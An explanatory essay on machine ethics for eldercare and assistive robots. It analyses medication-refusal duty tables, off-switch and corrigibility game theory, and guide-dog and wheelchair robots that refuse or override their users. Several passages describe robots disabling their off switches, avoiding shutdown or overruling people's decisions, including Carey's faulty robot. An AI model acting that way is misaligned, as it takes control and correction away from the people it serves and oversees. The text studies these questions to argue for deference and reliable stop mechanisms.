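The learned principle has ten clauses, and an action is preferable to another if it satisfies any of them. The seventh requires the action to be at least 1 better than the other on preventing harm. The action may be up to 1 worse on commitments and up to 2 worse on doing good, but no worse on preventing immobility. It may be worse by any amount on readiness, interaction and autonomy.

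Warning Ruth is 2 points better than charging on harm, 2 worse on readiness and 1 worse on autonomy, so it satisfies the seventh clause. Charging satisfies no clause when compared with warning. Warning also beats seeking a task, though it is 2 points worse on doing good, the most the clause allows.

Notifying would prevent harm as well as warning would, but it scores 1 lower on autonomy. The fifth clause favours warning because warning is no worse on any duty, and it would do so even if warning were 1 worse on readiness. So the robot warns Ruth that it will tell the overseer and puts off charging its battery.

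The seventh clause allows any loss of readiness, so no battery score could reverse this result. An action that does worse on harm can rank higher only under the first two clauses, which require it to do better on preventing long immobility. If Ruth had been motionless for hours, checking on her could therefore come before the tablet.

### When respect for the refusal gives way

The robot notifies the overseer if Ruth ignores the warning. Liao and colleagues don't give the scores for that moment, but a small change in the scores would be enough to produce this choice. For example, if a second warning scored 0 on preventing harm, because the first one failed, and notifying still scored 1, then notifying would be 1 better on harm. That would satisfy the seventh clause, however much worse notifying scored on autonomy.

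Ruth's refusal therefore doesn't count once the table shows a difference in harm. If missing the tablet did no harm and the whole harm column were 0, the robot would rank warning her below both charging and seeking a task, and it would leave her alone.

The earlier version of the robot drew this line more carefully. As Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes, the overseer entered the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long each would take to occur or be lost. The robot recalculated its scores as time passed. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give its principle, which has only three duties. Notifying is preferable to not notifying if

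- it does at least 1 better on harm, or
- it does at least 3 better on benefit, or
- it is no more than 1 worse on harm, 3 worse on benefit and 1 worse on autonomy.

Three illustrative refusals show the effect:

| What missing the dose costs | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little comfort | 0 | +2 | −2 | No |
| A large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Yes |
| Some harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Yes |

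The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which a robot called ETHEL reminds a man to take his medicine while he is busy talking. The medicine will only make him more comfortable, so ETHEL agrees when he asks to postpone it. By the time a second reminder is due, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores ETHEL this time. ETHEL explains the problem to him and, when he still doesn't agree to take the medicine, goes to find a nurse.

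None of the newer system's ten perceptions identifies the medicine, so it would produce the same table whether a person refused a painkiller or insulin. The newer robot can compare more kinds of task, but it has less of the information needed to judge a refusal well.

### What the tests covered

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority chose the same answer as the program on every question.

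This result is weaker than it looks, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, which the program gets right by design. Also, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The most disputed area was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Of the four areas, this is the closest to overriding Ruth.

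The test also did not include the seven-duty eldercare principle, which came later. The Nao demonstrations showed that a robot can run such a principle, but not that older people would accept its decisions or be better off for them. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that the only robots reasoning explicitly about ethics were a handful of laboratory prototypes, none of them in real-world use.

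### Who chooses the duties and the numbers

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the whole method depends on ethicists' intuitions. They cite research suggesting that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They also quote the Andersons' view that thinking long and deeply about ethics gives people real expertise. Even if that is true, an ethicist wouldn't know from that expertise how much Ruth minds having her daughter told.

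The same doubt applies to the numbers. Notifying lowers autonomy by 2 points in the Andersons' table, but Hooker and Kim argue that telling a supervisor doesn't in itself violate autonomy, because it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything she had planned. It would do so only if it led to a restriction and she hadn't given informed consent beforehand. This seems too narrow. If Ruth has asked the robot not to tell her daughter, a report takes that decision away from her even if nothing else changes. But Hooker and Kim are right about consent. The Andersons' robot has no perception for it, so its table would be the same whether Ruth had agreed to such reports or forbidden them.

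The Andersons' main safeguard is to keep people involved where the ethics is in dispute. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine sometimes can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. In the case of the refused dose, the dispute is over whether the robot should notify someone or stay silent. Handing the decision to a person usually counts as deferring, but here it would mean choosing to notify.

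The Andersons also hold that the people who design and build a robot are to blame for its unethical behaviour, which makes it more important to know who those people consulted. For the European project ACCOMPANY, Draper, Hervé and colleagues consulted possible users. They ran focus groups with older people in France, the Netherlands and the UK on the principles that should govern such robots. GenEth could take its cases from a group like that, or from Ruth herself, because the algorithm doesn't require the cases to come from an ethicist.

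With an explicit table, people can at least see what they are disputing. Liao and colleagues show how the robot could explain that it chose warning over charging because preventing harm mattered more than its battery and the loss of autonomy. Ruth's daughter could read this explanation and reply that the tablet isn't so important.

### Unfamiliar cases and unreliable sensors

GenEth's principles also apply to cases that nobody entered, and some of the results conflict. In the two-duty example, the training cases had harm differences of 0 and 2. Suppose that in a new case notifying is 1 better than silence on harm and 2 worse on autonomy. Notifying is then preferable under the first clause, but silence is preferable under the second.

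The full eldercare principle has the same problem. When Ruth has refused her dose and the battery is low, the fourth clause ranks seeking a task above charging, but the ninth ranks it below. Liao and colleagues' definition treats such a conflict as a tie. The tie is harmless here because both actions rank below warning and notifying. If they ranked highest, the robot would have no reason to recharge before its battery ran out.

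The Andersons call verdicts on untested cases provisional, and GenEth suggests what kind of case to add next. New cases can correct a threshold, but they help less when the robot can't perceive what makes a situation new. For example, if Ruth refuses the tablet because it makes her dizzy, the robot records only the refusal.

The robot's perceptions may also be wrong. The original system treats them all as facts, though Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they are often unreliable. In their example, a robot's sensors report both a low battery and a full one. They resolve the contradiction by adding rules under which a low reading rules out a full battery, but a full reading rules out a low one only if the battery is working normally. If the robot also detects a battery fault, it concludes that the battery is low.

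That works when perceptions contradict each other, but a mistaken perception can be consistent with all the others. If the robot mishears "I've taken it" as a refusal, for example, it will warn Ruth about a tablet she has already swallowed. Yes-or-no perceptions also don't record how sure the robot is, so it acts the same whether it is 60% or 99% sure of a refusal. Anderson and Anderson answer that probability should affect the scores that go into the principle rather than the principle itself. This is reasonable, but the published table doesn't do it. A robot that could ask "Did you say you don't want it?" would avoid many of these mistakes, but asking is not among the six actions.

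### Two other ways to order tasks

Jason Wilson, who designed the Assist system of graded hints, worked at Tufts University on how a robot could respond when someone refuses medicine. His paper *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* describes a woman, Patty, who is distressed and won't take her medicine. Her robot, SAM, could cry or threaten to shut down until she gives in, give her the medicine against her will, reason with her, or express concern and listen.

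In Wilson's design, fixed prohibitions first block some actions outright, such as emotional manipulation. The robot then simulates the consequences of each remaining action and estimates its value, adjusted for empathy. Social norms and similar past situations can also guide the choice. Harm counts for more if it is a means to the robot's goal than if it is only a side effect.

Empathy can change which option scores higher, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Patty taking her medicine is worth 10. Reasoning with her has a 50% chance of success but upsets her, which subtracts 2, so it is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Listening has only a 10% chance but comforts her, which adds 1, so it is worth 1 + 1 = 2. If empathy doubles the weight of her feelings, reasoning falls to 5 − 4 = 1 and listening rises to 1 + 2 = 3.

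Wilson points out that listening may also build trust and make later conversations go better. The Andersons' robot can't listen, since its only responses to a refusal are a warning and a report. Fixed prohibitions also protect Patty in ways that no score can outweigh, but somebody still has to choose the prohibitions and the values. An earlier version of the model closely matched people's judgements about trolley problems, in which saving five people means letting one die. Wilson had yet to evaluate the model on a robot dealing with medication.

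Researchers at the University of York focus on whether the robot can carry out its tasks safely. Their software represents the home as places joined by paths, each with a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through (Stefanakos, 2026, *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*). Suppose the short way to the kitchen has two stretches with probabilities of 99% and 80%, and a longer way has three stretches of 98% each. The robot has a 79% chance of getting through on the short way and a 94% chance on the longer one, so it may take the longer one.

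The software also chooses the order of tasks in different rooms, balancing safety and efficiency. Before the robot sets off, a mathematical check calculates how likely each plan is to succeed. The robot predicts where people will walk and replans if they do something else. If it can't find a safe enough route, it may ask the person to move aside, or stop and wait. The team tested this in simulation and in a home-like setting with TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm. TIAGo avoided collisions even when people didn't move as predicted.

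The Andersons' ranking compares single actions at one moment, so a robot with a low battery might warn Ruth, wait for her reply, and run out of power before it can notify anyone. With York's method, the robot would check the whole sequence in advance, including the charge it needed, and might find that five minutes on the charger would let it do everything. York's method doesn't address whether Ruth's refusal should stand, but a robot could combine the two approaches, using duties to decide which tasks matter and a planner to fit them in.

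### What newer systems have kept

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, use the Andersons' medication dilemma to test a simulated robot. Like the Andersons' robot, it scores actions on values and uses an expert's verdicts, but it doesn't learn a principle from them. It starts with two fixed rules, to obey the user and to report a dose that the resident acknowledged but didn't take. It then estimates how each action would affect well-being and autonomy, and looks up the most similar cases judged by an experienced care practitioner. The robot can break a rule if the practitioner's verdicts support doing so and the result fits the robot's "character", a group of settings for how much it values autonomy and well-being and how much risk it accepts.

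The researchers tested robots with four different characters on medicines of differing importance. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four alerted a care worker at the first opportunity. Their responses differed for a painkiller when the resident had missed no earlier doses. A robot set to favour autonomy and tolerate risk eventually just recorded the missed dose, while one set to favour well-being reminded the resident again and then raised the alarm. A third, set to favour autonomy but avoid risk, kept reminding the resident, although this does little to respect autonomy.

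Two ethicists mostly rated the robots' behaviour between 3 and 5 out of 5. No older people took part, and Ramanayake and Nallur say the system is too simple for real use.

Intuition Robotics, which makes a companion robot for older people living alone, wrote ethical guidance for the team building its AI tools. Berlinger (2026) analyses this document in *Building a companion*.

Ramanayake and Nallur's adjustable character is probably more useful for someone like Ruth, because it allows for disagreement that the Andersons' method is meant to remove beforehand. In Ramanayake and Nallur's example, a care facility chooses the settings, but in Ruth's own home she would be the obvious person to choose them. She could reasonably want one setting for her blood-pressure tablets and another for her painkillers.

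## When a robot should yield to an instruction and when it should refuse

Ruth will sometimes give her robot an order that conflicts with the settings she chose. She may tell it to stop clearing her desk when its program rates clearing the desk highly, or to drive her wheelchair forward when its sensors detect a step. The formal argument for yielding comes from research on a very simple order, the order to switch off.

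### Why a robot gains by letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action, such as throwing out the papers on Ruth's desk, but is unsure whether she wants it. It can act at once and disable its off switch so that nobody can interfere. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

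Let *U* be the value of the action to Ruth, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot's only aim is to do well by her, but it doesn't know *U*. Acting at once is worth the average of *U* over all the possibilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and Ruth judges well, she allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative, so she gets *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off in every case, and so also on average. Its average is strictly higher than both if the robot thinks that the action might help and might harm.

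Suppose throwing out the papers is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, because the pile may contain a letter she needs.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (70%) | Letter is in the pile (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let Ruth decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting her decide gains 6 over acting, which is the 30% chance of avoiding a loss of 20. (The game treats her answer as free, unlike the act-or-ask rule.)

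The robot gains from waiting only if her choice is linked to what is good for her. If a passer-by pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that treats a press of its off switch as a random failure therefore has no reason to keep the switch working.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that Ruth makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whatever is in the pile. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

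0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

The robot does better by deferring to Ruth than by ignoring her as long as *e*, the chance that she judges wrongly, is below 6/13, or about 46%, which is close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

That tolerance shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. With the same stakes, the limit is

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Deferring is better if Ruth's error rate is below |
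|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure it is right would overrule a woman who is right 97 times in 100. This leaves her better off on average if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise the robot will ignore her when she most needs it to listen.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are slightly more generous and assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They say a self-driving car should not defer to a toddler riding alone, so the toddler should not have an off switch. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A robot that estimated *e* from Ruth's behaviour could easily mistake the effects of her weak arm and slow speech for errors of judgement, for example by counting a slip of the joystick or a late answer as a bad decision. Impaired judgement, as in dementia, can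 raise *e*, though only for some decisions.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people judge imperfectly, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. But designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot does little useful work, even though it is easy to correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of useful work grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a multi-task robot does.

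### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game covers one decision, but Ruth gives orders all day, and a robot can learn from them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who usually orders the best action. Each time there were ten possible actions, which differed in ten features. The robot used the orders to estimate how much the person cared about each feature, then took the action that was best according to that estimate, even if the person had ordered another.

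If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better when the person makes mistakes. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in fact best. It eventually gained the most from disobeying the most error-prone people, but those gains took longer to reach because it learned less from their orders.

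A robot may wrongly override an order when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose that Ruth's robot compares mugs by weight, size and distance, but cannot represent that her sister made the heavy blue one. Whenever Ruth orders the blue mug, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a lighter one. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make a robot obey somewhat more than it should, which does much less harm. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

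They also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of whether it agrees with them. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model can't explain the orders people are giving, so it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped the robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

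The simulations involved no people, and in them obeying an order has no value beyond that of the action ordered. But Ruth may value being obeyed even when she has picked the worse mug. That strengthens the paper's practical advice that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience until their models are much better.

### A robot that is confident and wrong

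Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty is a poor safeguard because it fails together with the rest of the robot's software. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot works towards a goal that only the person knows.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case it is. In 10% of robots, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot reads the −50 as +54. The risky action then looks better than the safe one in both cases, so nothing the person says can change the robot's choice. In 5% of games (10% × 50%), a faulty robot takes the risky action when it is worth −50. These losses lower the average payoff by 2.5 per game, which is more than the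 person can gain in the other games. A shutdown order doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because a faulty robot will still calculate that the risky action is better.

Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code the shutdown so that the robot can't decide whether to comply. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. The payoff is 1 from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, so the average payoff is 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the shutdown button works, a faulty one will do so, and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working robot may then shut itself down to get the reward.

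For a home robot, this is a good argument for a stop button that works independently of the planning software. One small component is much easier to check than a whole model of what Ruth wants. She also has to be able to reach the button with her good arm, and stopping has to be safe, so a robot arm holding hot soup over her lap should freeze rather than go limp.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points to another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged. If the robot has another way to learn what a person wants, it may prefer to disable the switch, use that other source and then decide. Ruth's robot could check its records of her habits or telephone her daughter. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold. These include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what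 the person has observed, and few households would meet either condition for long.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a separate goal. The robot has five goals in strict order of priority: wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid effects that close off later options, and do the task. The goals are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for failing a higher goal. The robot therefore waits no matter how sure it is or how often the person errs.

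Nayebi also proves that being correctable and being beneficial are independent. A robot can obey every order to stop and still do more harm than good. It is guaranteed to be beneficial only if the person stops it whenever stopping would be better, and if stopping is not itself harmful on average. The first condition is hard to meet for someone who may be asleep or watching television. When Ruth is lying unconscious in the bathroom, a robot whose highest goal is to wait for her decision will wait, unless its designers have ruled out waiting when nobody can answer.

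A different reply concerns how the robot interprets what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places one.

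Suppose a person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot is 75% sure they want the other shape, with one block at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. If the robot interprets this literally, the move fits both shapes, and someone who wanted the other shape would start at the side half the time. The robot's confidence in the wrong shape drops only to 60%, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have become certain of the wrong shape. Whenever its initial confidence in that shape is above two thirds, no move by the person can correct it.

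Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Only one of the shapes has a block on top, and someone who wanted that shape would have started there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape. It then finishes the right shape however sure it was at the start. This works well if people choose their moves to be informative, but if Ruth wanted a block on top and absent-mindedly began at the side, the robot would build the wrong shape. The example is also computed, and the person in it can communicate only by placing blocks. If the robot could understand speech, the person could more simply tell it "no, the other one."

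### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far we have assumed that Ruth knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that always deferring can be a mistake even when the person judges perfectly.

In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

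| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best by approving when she has the new system and refusing when she has the old one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant gains the +3 that she would have blocked, without making the crash (−5) more likely.

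Garber and colleagues prove that the robot or the person can make the decision alone if that side knows everything the other knows, or if the other can pass on everything it has observed. Smaller improvements in information or communication can backfire. In some cases, giving the person more information makes an optimal robot defer less.

A robot that can talk should report what it knows when it asks a question. Leaving the decision to Ruth is much safer if the robot says "The handle is still hot. Shall I pass you the pan?" than if it only asks "Shall I pass you the pan?" Cases are harder when the robot has seen a danger and there is no time to explain.

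### Guide dogs that refuse

Guide dogs also have to decide when to refuse an instruction. A handler who wants a stalled dog to move on says "hop up", but trainers teach the dog to ignore the command if obeying would be dangerous, for example when a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. The handler knows where they are going, but the dog can see traffic that the handler may not.

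Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, challenged researchers to build a robot that could do the same. They estimate that only about 2% of blind people in the United States work with a guide dog, and that breeding, raising, training and placing one takes up to two years and more than $50,000. They divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, which a robot at a kerb might go through as follows:

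1. It has a standing aim, to keep the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, which is to reach the chemist's.
3. It infers how the handler means to get there, by crossing at this corner.
4. It checks this plan against its aims and finds that a car is approaching.
5. It settles the conflict, by waiting for the car to pass or leading the way to another crossing.

By this definition, a wheelchair with a fixed limit that keeps it from hitting walls is not intelligently disobedient, because the limit doesn't depend on what the driver is trying to do. It applies equally to a driver who hasn't noticed the wall and one who wants to park beside it.

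Mirsky and Stone credit Tachi and Komoriya with the first robotic guide dog, which had a form of intelligent disobedience for avoiding obstacles. Recent prototypes have mostly focused on finding a safe path. Summer, the robot in *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022), compares 40 possible paths and takes the one with the best score. The handler's cue to turn raises the scores of some paths but doesn't override the comparison, so a cue given too early doesn't send the pair into a wall. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), the handler also gives the general direction, and the robot chooses the path and avoids obstacles in places it has never mapped.

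Work on refusing an order outright is less developed. *See Spot Guide* (2024) compares the skills of a guide dog with those of Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, and lists intelligent disobedience for the robot only as "possible". *GuideNav* (2025) tested its robot in a standard guide dog evaluation, with a blindfolded trainer as the user and a second trainer as the examiner, and also with three experienced handlers. That evaluation would be a sensible place to test refusals. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) notes that research still pays little attention to the robot and the person as a moving pair. A knee-high robot can walk under a barrier that would hit its handler in the chest, so it has to judge danger by the handler's body rather than its own.

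*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide that can only obey or refuse the moves a handler proposes. The handler can tell whether a move leads straight to the goal, but only the guide can tell whether it is harmful. If a safe route exists, they reach the goal when both use their best strategies, even though the guide gets no reward for reaching it. A designer could therefore build a robot that recognizes and refuses dangerous instructions without knowing where the user wants to go.

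If no safe route exists, the pair can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the guide prevents every harm but the handler never arrives. Their scoring makes this worse because the guide earns a point for each harmful move it blocks, so it scores highest when the handler keeps proposing such moves. A real robot should probably lose points for every minute the person is stuck. The model also assumes that the street never changes and that the guide never misjudges a danger, and the paper reports no trial with people.

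### Checks before accepting an order

A robot can have reasons other than danger to refuse an instruction. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes a procedure by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that a robot can run before accepting an instruction. The procedure takes into account competing goals, social obligations and the expected consequences of complying, and the robot can explain why it refuses.

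In Ruth's home, these conditions would produce different refusals. If she asks for her glasses while the arm is holding her tea, the robot has a competing goal and should say that it will fetch them in a minute. If a visitor's child orders it to bring the car keys, it has no obligation to obey, though it might if Ruth gave the same order. If she asks it to put a metal bowl in the microwave, it should refuse because the metal could spark and start a fire. If the robot explains its refusal, Ruth can wait, confirm the child's request or choose another bowl. A bare "I can't do that" would leave her to guess the reason, and someone who speaks slowly may give up instead of asking.

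The robot also has to understand an order before it can refuse it, an argument Mirsky cites from Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz. A robot that brings the soup because it misheard "don't bring the soup" has made an error, even if it looks defiant.

Mirsky wants robots to check the plan behind an order as well as the order itself. A guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler can't manage. It can then suggest another route at the turn instead of refusing later at the kerb. This is usually kinder, since a person can consider a suggestion in her own time, but it only works if the robot has guessed the destination correctly.

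### Wheelchairs that overrule their drivers

Smart wheelchairs raise the same question in a more physical form, because the user sits in them. Xi and Shino (2020), in *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation*, sort these wheelchairs into three kinds. The first intervenes only in predefined situations, such as when the chair nears an obstacle. The second estimates the destination, plans several paths and uses the driver's signals to choose between them, which leaves the driver with much less control. The third continually rates the driving and gives the driver more or less control accordingly.

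Xi and Shino's own chair resembles the third kind. It blends the driver's speed with a planner's, using the same kind of formula as a shared-control arm. Turning has a separate weight because people with severe disabilities operate a chair quite differently when turning than when going straight. The program learns the weights during use, with rewards for safe, comfortable progress and for leaving control with the driver. The researchers included the second reward because too much help makes people stop trying, and disuse can weaken their remaining abilities. They compare the program to a driving instructor who steps in only when necessary.

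In the experiments, the chair adjusted the weights gradually, drove safely and made full use of the drivers' signals, though the results varied greatly with the type of user. These results are encouraging for steering, but they aren't evidence that drivers accept being overruled. Testing that would require a study in which the chair stops people who want to keep going.

Blending and stopping also differ near an obstacle. If Ruth pushes the joystick towards a wall at 1 metre per second and the planner's speed is 0, an equal blend still moves her towards the wall at half a metre per second. She stops only if the planner has all the control. A chair that halts at a fixed distance is more predictable, because she can learn where it will stop. But if that distance is 40 centimetres, she can't get her knees under the kitchen table. She is then in a safety trap, because the chair prevents every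 collision but also keeps her from eating dinner at the table.

A better chair would estimate whether she means to approach the table and, if so, slow down and let her make contact at a harmless speed. Mirsky counts a wheelchair as intelligently disobedient if it combines the driver's instructions with its own aims in this way, but not if it has a fixed limit. At the top of a staircase, the chair hardly needs to consider what she intends, because nobody drives a powered wheelchair down the stairs on purpose.

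### Refusing to help and taking control

Mirsky distinguishes a guide dog that refuses to cross from one that briefly takes control of the route by pulling its handler away from an obstacle. The difference matters for user autonomy. If Ruth's robot refuses to bring her a ladder, she is no worse off than if she had no robot, and she can still argue with it, ask a neighbour or change her mind. If it takes the ladder out of her hands, it stops her from doing something she could have done if she had no robot.

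Refusing an order and taking control also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a handler orders a robot to cross a road 1,000 times, and a car is coming on 20 of those occasions. The robot recognises 95% of the dangerous crossings and wrongly reports danger at 5% of the safe ones. It then refuses correctly 19 times and needlessly 49 times, so 72% of its refusals are mistaken. If each needless refusal delays her by ten seconds, she loses about eight minutes in total but avoids stepping in front of 19 cars, which is well worth the delay. If the robot instead dragged her sideways whenever it detected danger, it would do so needlessly 49 times, and any of those could make her fall. Sensors that are accurate enough for refusing orders may therefore be far from accurate enough for taking control.

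Even minor mistakes matter, because a handler who finds that seven refusals in ten were pointless may start to override them all. Mirsky warns that a refusal that goes against people's intuition can erode trust even when it turns out well. She cites a study in which people trusted a system more and performed better when they could ask for explanations as needed than when it gave them a fixed series of explanations. A guide robot could at least say "car" when it stops. Once the handler knows what the robot has seen, it can usually return the decision to her.

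Refusing an instruction amounts to taking control when the person has no alternative to the robot. A handler can let go of the harness and walk on, but someone who can't walk is stuck if her wheelchair refuses to move, and a refusal that lasts all afternoon confines her as effectively as a locked door. The more a person depends on a machine, the shorter its refusals should be, and the easier it should be to override them or call someone. Stopping can also put a person in danger. If a car appears when the handler is halfway across the road, the robot should pull her towards the kerb rather than merely stop.

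Mirsky and Stone go further and want a guide robot to overrule its handler in certain hazardous situations, with enough force to hold her back. They acknowledge that this may conflict with her autonomy and that the designers become accountable for the result. The force should at least be proportionate to the danger, since a drift towards the edge of the pavement calls for much less than an oncoming car. In one of Mirsky's later examples, a writing program corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This is harder to defend because the user already had the information and made a decision, so the program is overriding that decision rather than supplying something the user lacks.

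### Refusals that a user can accept beforehand

People who work with guide dogs have in effect agreed to some disobedience. They train with a new dog for about two weeks and know it will sometimes ignore their instructions. Their consent is fairly easy to respect because the refusals serve something they want, depend on facts they can't see, and end when the danger passes.

Ruth could agree to similar refusals by her own machines. Her wheelchair may stop at the top of the stairs. The arm may keep hold of a cup until it senses her grip, even if she has told it to let go. The robot may refuse to drive while its sensors are faulty. She can understand each rule and try it out, and she would probably not want the opposite on reflection. A rule such as "refuse anything unsafe" is too vague to agree to, because she can't predict what it would cover. Mirsky says that the limits within which a machine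 may act independently must be clearly defined, and that its human designers should keep ultimate control. For a robot in someone's home, that leaves out the person who lives there, who has the strongest claim to control it. Designers may have to set the rule about stairs, but Ruth should decide how close her chair may come to the table.

Refusals that concern the user's tastes or values are more difficult. Suppose she tells the robot in January to refuse if she asks for a cigarette, and in March she asks for one. The January instruction was hers, so following it would not simply impose someone else's view. But she knows everything in March that she knew in January, and the robot has no hidden danger to report. If she also agreed to a delay, the robot could remind her of what she said, wait ten minutes, and then bring the cigarette. This would protect her from an impulse without binding her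 permanently to her earlier decision. If her daughter had given the January instruction, the robot would not have this reason to delay.

The robot should refuse some instructions whether or not Ruth accepted this when she bought it. For example, she can't authorise it to hurt a visitor. But it should obey her when she tells it to stop, and almost no agreement she signs in advance should allow it to keep moving after that, except for the second or two it needs to put her down safely.

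## The proposal to give robots practical wisdom

Ruth can agree in advance that her wheelchair will stop at the top of the stairs, but nobody can write a rule for every decision in her home. If she skipped a tablet because it made her dizzy, a good carer would notice the dizziness, remember that the pharmacy changed the tablets last week, and judge whether to press her, wait an hour or ring the surgery. Some philosophers and engineers want robots to have this kind of judgement, which they call artificial phronesis, after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

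### What Aristotle expects of a wise person

Aristotle thinks that practical wisdom depends on knowing particulars as well as general truths. For example, someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, a robot with a duty to prevent harm lacks the particular knowledge it needs until it can tell that this tablet is making Ruth dizzy today.

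People learn about particulars through experience, which is why Aristotle says that the young can be excellent at geometry but not yet wise. Upbringing and practice also train people's feelings. A person of good character feels fear, anger or sympathy at the right time and towards the right people, and this helps them see what matters. A neighbour who is fond of Ruth may notice that she looks pale before working out why that matters.

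Wise deliberation also aims at a good life as a whole. Aristotle calls the ability to reach any goal, good or bad, "cleverness". Good character makes the goal right, and practical wisdom finds the way to it. A robot that got Ruth to swallow every tablet would be clever, but whether it served her well would depend on how the tablets affected her life.

### Aquinas on taking advice

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, called the virtue of practical wisdom *prudentia* and divided it into eight parts in the *Summa Theologiae*. The examples from Ruth's home are invented.

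| Part of prudence | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps what experience has taught | Ruth was dizzy after the last two doses |
| Understanding | Grasps what matters in this case | She is refusing because of the dizziness |
| Teachability (*docilitas*) | Learns from other people | Asking her or a pharmacist about it |
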